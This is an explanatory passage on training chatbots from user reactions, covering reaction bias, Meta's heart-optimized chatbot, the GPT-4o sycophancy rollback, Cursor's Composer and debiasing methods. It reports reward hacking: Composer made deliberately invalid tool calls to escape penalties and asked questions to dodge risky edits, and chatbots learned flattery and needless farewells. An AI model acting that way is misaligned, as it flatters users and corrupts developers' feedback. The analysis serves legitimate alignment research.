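A reward model trained to predict whether a reaction is positive would learn these percentages. It would score answers at ln(280/60), or 1.54, and questions at ln(70/60), or 0.15. With β = 0.1, the gap of 1.39 multiplies the odds of answering instead of asking by about a million in the optimal policy, although users like both equally. More data would not correct this error, because it is systematic.

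The general rule is

odds of approval among reactions = true odds of satisfaction × (propensity if satisfied / propensity if dissatisfied)

Low coverage alone therefore does not bias the approval rate. If users reacted to 4% of answers and 1% of questions whether or not they were satisfied, approval would be 70% for both. The developer would have fewer labels for questions, as with the long conversations in the previous section.

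When propensities do depend on satisfaction, a developer who knows them can correct the bias by dividing each count by its propensity. For answers, 280/0.04 gives 7,000 satisfied users and 60/0.02 gives 3,000 dissatisfied ones. For questions, 70/0.01 and 60/0.02 give the same totals, so satisfaction is 70% for both.

Normally, however, nobody knows the propensities. For clarifying questions, the developer sees 70 thumbs-up, 60 thumbs-down and 9,870 responses without a reaction. The counts would be the same if only 54% of users were satisfied, and satisfied and dissatisfied users both reacted 1.3% of the time. The developer could calculate one propensity from the other, because the numbers of satisfied and dissatisfied users must add up to 10,000, but the product's records contain neither propensity.

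### What happened when Meta trained on hearts

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained its general chatbot, Meta AI, to earn more "love" reactions. Users gave this reaction to about 0.1% of messages, by pressing and holding the message and choosing a heart. The researchers argue that paid labelers who follow a company's guidelines may not share the priorities of everyday users.

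They considered three signals and chose hearts partly because these were most strongly linked to whether new users were still active in their second week. If the share of a user's first-day messages with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher, compared with 5% for a thumbs-up. This is only a correlation, and people who already like a product may both give hearts and come back.

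The team then trained a reward model on a million conversations, of which 100,000 ended in a heart. Every response without a heart counted as a negative example, so the data didn't distinguish a pleased user who didn't react from an annoyed one.

This reward model predicted users' hearts well. Its average scores for ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained to earn hearts, had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that real users gave.

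Next, the researchers trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three used the same reward models for helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, but the weight on predicted hearts differed. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users:

| Measure | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million responses | about 1,000 | about 1,100 | about 1,280 |
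| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% with the smaller weight and 28% with the larger one, though the margin of error for the first figure runs from about 1% to 19%. Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%, but percentages of a reward score mean little because its zero point is arbitrary. Differences between scores are easier to interpret. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.25 means that labelers would prefer the original version to the one with the larger weight about 56% of the time.

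The chatbot became more cheerful, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship advice and casual companionship. It also learned to end conversations. People often give a heart as they say goodbye, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. In one case, the chatbot replied to a user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting. The version with the larger weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn when the user's messages made no sense.

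Farewells probably explain little of the 28% increase. If they still earned twice the usual number of hearts, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase hearts by about 2%. Most of the rest presumably came from the warmer tone. Both versions optimized for hearts also ended about half as many responses with a follow-up question, the kind of change the worked example predicts.

The researchers also noticed that their reward model was poor at telling factual responses from false ones and sometimes penalized justified refusals. They relied on the separate safety reward to offset those penalties.

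The format of the labels seems to matter less than who supplies them. In a side experiment, Han and colleagues took the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, kept one response from each pair and labeled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these labels was only 3% less accurate at predicting comparisons than one trained on the full pairs. But paid workers had judged every pair in that dataset, so it had none of the gaps that arise when users decide whether to react.

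### The four biases in Meta's character chatbots

Nie and colleagues, the Meta team that built the character chatbots described in the previous section, decided against training on reactions in this way. They tried predicting five signals: whether the user continued within ten minutes, gave a heart, gave a thumbs-up, gave a thumbs-down or wrote feedback. In a small study, predictions of continuing and of thumbs-up agreed well with the main reward model, which they had trained on labelers' comparisons. But they found four biases that made the signals unsafe to optimize directly.

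**Delayed feedback.** Users tended not to react to a clarifying question early in a conversation, then gave a thumbs-up to the concrete answer it led to. The model trained to predict thumbs-up therefore gave higher scores to long answers than to questions, even when the question had made the answer possible.

Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing them a good night. Rewarding these messages encouraged flattery, much as rewarding heart reactions encouraged farewells in Meta AI.

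**Uneven ratios of positive to negative reactions.** The ratio varied greatly between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could predict reactions by recognizing the use rather than judging the response. Suppose role-play and image generation receive equal numbers of reactions, of which 90% are positive in role-play and 60% in image generation. A model that knows only the use will rank a randomly chosen liked response above a randomly chosen disliked one 70% of the time, counting ties as half. The heart model's score of 85% on the same kind of test may partly reflect this shortcut, because that test also compared responses from different conversations.

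The models relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation and too little on the latest response.

Nie and colleagues therefore used the predictions of continuing and thumbs-up only as extra scores for ranking candidate responses. The language model writes several responses to a prompt and is then trained to imitate the best one. Choosing the best of k responses can make any one response at most k times as likely, whereas reinforcement learning has no such limit. The limit offers less protection if a developer repeats the selection many times. Han and colleagues also chose the best of four responses, but they did so over about 10,000 training steps, and their chatbot learned to say goodbye too often.

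The failure of version 12 also influenced the decision, since users engaged with it less even though the reward model strongly preferred it. Since then, the team has aimed for each new version to beat its predecessor about 60% of the time according to the reward model, and has treated anything above 65% as a warning. The team still tests each version by how much people use it, so user behavior still shapes the model from one version to the next, though more slowly than if every training step rewarded engagement.

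### What role did thumbs play in the GPT-4o update?

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's own explanation is more qualified than the claim, often made about this episode, that it proves training on thumbs-up ratings makes a model sycophantic.

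In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. In a longer account, it later said the update had combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and user feedback, and an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It said the ratings can favor agreeable responses and so "likely" amplified the shift. OpenAI called this an early assessment and didn't claim that the ratings alone had caused the problem.

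A small change in how rewards are weighted can reverse which of two responses scores higher. If the main signal and thumbs disagreed by the same amounts as the pharmacists and the public in the earlier example, an honest response would score 0.2 higher than a flattering one with weights of 80% and 20%, but 0.2 lower with weights of 70% and 30%. OpenAI has not published the real weights, so nobody outside the company can tell how close they were to the point where the ranking reverses.

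The tests before release had a related weakness. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and looked at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The users seemed to like it. But a test that counts thumbs can't reveal much about the harm of training on thumbs, because a model that has learned to please people will also do well in the test. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the users' response was positive. None of its release checks tested for sycophancy. Afterwards it promised to add such a test, to let behavior problems block a release even when user tests look good, and to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

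A later Wall Street Journal article, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025, quoted on ziyunli's personal site), suggests that user preferences had shaped GPT-4o more broadly. According to people involved in the training, ChatGPT asked users to choose between two responses millions of times a day, and these choices were a large part of why people liked GPT-4o. Early versions trained heavily on such signals improved little on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning.

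OpenAI continued to pursue the approach. In a memo in early December 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called for "better use of user signals", according to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, which cites the same newspaper. Futurism takes this to mean a push for engagement even if that makes models more sycophantic, but the phrase could also mean correcting the signals' biases.

### A coding model that avoided bad grades

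A policy can also learn to influence whether it receives a label at all. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains its model on users' reactions. It can produce an updated model from them about every five hours.

Cursor's model, Composer, calls tools, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded every example with an invalid call. During training, Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because it was never penalized for those examples.

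If a success earns 1 point and a failure loses 1 point, attempting a task with a 30% chance of success is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average. A broken call is worth 0 because the example is discarded, so it scores better than an attempt whenever failure is more likely than success. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

Clarifying questions gave Composer another loophole. Part of its reward came from the edits it made to users' code, and it could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking a question instead. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward. Meta's chatbots, by contrast, asked fewer questions when rewarded for hearts, because a question was less likely to earn one.

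Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real people are trying to get work done, and that each attempt exposes a fault in the reward that the company can fix. Tests on users offer some support for this. The share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. But both loopholes showed up in Cursor's statistics, and a hidden flaw may not. A programmer who is happy with code that contains one will keep the code and won't complain, so the reward will count the code as a success.

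### Estimating the satisfaction of users who don't react

Some researchers try to estimate propensities from the reactions themselves. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, propose a method called ImplicitRM for signals such as copying, where the absence of a reaction could mean anything. They divide cases into four groups according to whether the user is satisfied and whether the user is "active", meaning that they would copy a response if they liked it:

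| User | Active | Passive |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | Copies the response | Doesn't copy |
| Dissatisfied | Doesn't copy | Doesn't copy |

Only satisfied, active users leave a trace, and the developer can't tell the other three groups apart. ImplicitRM estimates how likely each group is and trains on the estimates:

1. A fixed language model converts the prompt and response into a list of numbers.
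2. One small network uses these to estimate the chance that the user is satisfied, and another estimates the chance that the user is active.
3. If the user copied the response, the method assigns the case to the satisfied, active group. Otherwise it uses the two estimates to divide the case among the remaining groups.
4. The satisfaction network trains on the total probability of the two satisfied groups, and the activity network on that of the two active groups.
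5. The process repeats with the updated networks, and the satisfaction network becomes the reward model.

Suppose the networks estimate that 70% of users are satisfied with a certain kind of response and 4% are active. They then expect 2.8% of users to copy it. Among the other 97.2%, the chance that a user is satisfied but passive is

(0.7 × 0.96) / 0.972 = 69%

So the method treats a response that nobody copied as probably satisfactory, where the heart model would have treated it as a failure.

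Wang and colleagues prove that the training loss is unbiased if the estimated group probabilities equal the true ones. This condition is demanding, because anyone who knew the true probabilities would already know how satisfied users are. The copying rate alone doesn't determine them. If 2.8% of users copy a response, perhaps 70% are satisfied and 4% are active, or perhaps 28% are satisfied and 10% are active. Either pair predicts the data perfectly, and the training steps above would leave either one unchanged. The two networks also have the same structure and inputs, so nothing in the loss determines which one should measure satisfaction. To separate satisfaction from activity, a developer needs an additional assumption or information from outside the reactions.

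The published tests don't show whether ImplicitRM can do this with real users, because the reactions were simulated. The researchers took the same three datasets as in the tests of SelectiveRM, converted the ratings to good or bad, and hid the labels of all the bad responses and some of the good ones. They then measured how well each method recovered the original labels, again by R² (1 is perfect):

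| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating no reaction as dislike | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Best rival method | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Treating users' silence as dislike works badly. A Qwen model trained with ImplicitRM's rewards responded safely to 93% of a set of harmful requests, compared with 84% when the rewards came from the simplest method.

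But the simulation based the chance of a reaction only on whether the response was good, then hid positive reactions at random. A good farewell was therefore as likely to get a reaction as a good clarifying question, which Meta found to be false. In tests with fewer reactions, at least 10% of the good responses still got one, which is probably far more than real chatbots get. The method also treats every reaction as a sign of approval, and Wang and colleagues leave accidental clicks to future work.

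### Asking a random sample of users

The outside information could come from a survey. Suppose the developer picks 5,000 final answers and 5,000 clarifying questions at random and asks each user whether the response was satisfactory. If 22% of satisfied users and 18% of dissatisfied ones reply, the developer gets 1,040 replies for each kind of response, 74% of them positive. The true figure is 70%, so the survey is off by 4 points. Approval among voluntary reactions was off by 12 points for answers and 16 for questions. If reply rates are the same for answers and questions, the comparison between them is also correct, because both figures are too high by the same amount.

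A survey is more accurate because the developer chooses whom to ask, and users choose only whether to reply. That choice can still cause bias, so a high response rate matters more than a large number of replies. If only 20% of users reply and 70% of them are satisfied, overall satisfaction could in principle be anywhere from 14% to 94%. If 80% reply and 70% of them are satisfied, the range is 56% to 76%.

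Survey results can also make existing reactions more useful. If a survey shows that 70% of users are satisfied with clarifying questions, and 0.7% of all users give them a thumbs-up, then satisfied users' propensity to give a thumbs-up is 0.7/70, or 1%. The developer can use this figure to correct millions of other reactions to similar questions. If the company moves the button or the policy's responses change, the estimate will be outdated and the developer would have to repeat the survey.

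ChatGPT also asked users to choose between two responses shown side by side, instead of waiting for them to volunteer a judgment. Frequent requests annoy people, and sampling users at random doesn't stop those who enjoy flattery from choosing the flattering response. Users asked right after reading a response can't know whether its advice will turn out well a month later.

### What users know that judges miss

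Despite these problems, users have information that nobody else has, such as whether the code they were given ran or the museum they were sent to was open. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tested how much written complaints help a model correct its responses.

For one test, they planted errors in responses to 500 difficult requests, for example by reversing a condition or removing a crucial detail, and wrote simulated complaints. For another, they took 1,000 complaints from real conversations. Two models revised each response, once with the complaint and once without it. An AI judge that had seen the complaint then checked whether the revision had fixed the problem. A second check gave the judge both revisions without the complaint and asked which was better. The last column covers only cases where the complaint had made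 the difference between success and failure:

| Model and errors | Fixed without the complaint | Fixed with the complaint | Judge preferred the fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, planted | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B, real | 26% | 53% | 54% |

Complaints helped both models in both tests. But when only the revision made with the complaint solved the problem, the judge often chose the other revision or called a tie. A developer who used such a judge to decide whether user feedback is worth having could wrongly conclude that it isn't.

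The evidence from planted errors is stronger than the evidence from real complaints, because people who checked a sample of the verdicts agreed well with the AI judge on planted errors (a kappa of 0.81) but poorly on real complaints (0.24). The judge had an advantage in the first check because it had information about what to look for, so the results show the value of the information in a complaint more than any general weakness of AI judges.

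Written complaints contain much more information than a thumbs-down, which doesn't show what was wrong, but they may reflect only one user's preferences. A model that sorted the real complaints classified only 48% of them as relevant to everyone who might ask the same question. Many of the others were personal, as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should have been vegan. That user should get a different recipe, but a reward model trained on the complaint as a general label would learn to score non-vegan pasta recipes lower.

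A developer can use complaints to find failures, then have labelers judge those responses again with the complaint in view. This keeps the information in the complaints and avoids the worst of the bias, because the labeler knows what the user knew and the reward doesn't depend on whether satisfied users happened to click. Complaints can't show how common each failure is, so the developer also needs a random sample of conversations to decide how much weight to give each one.
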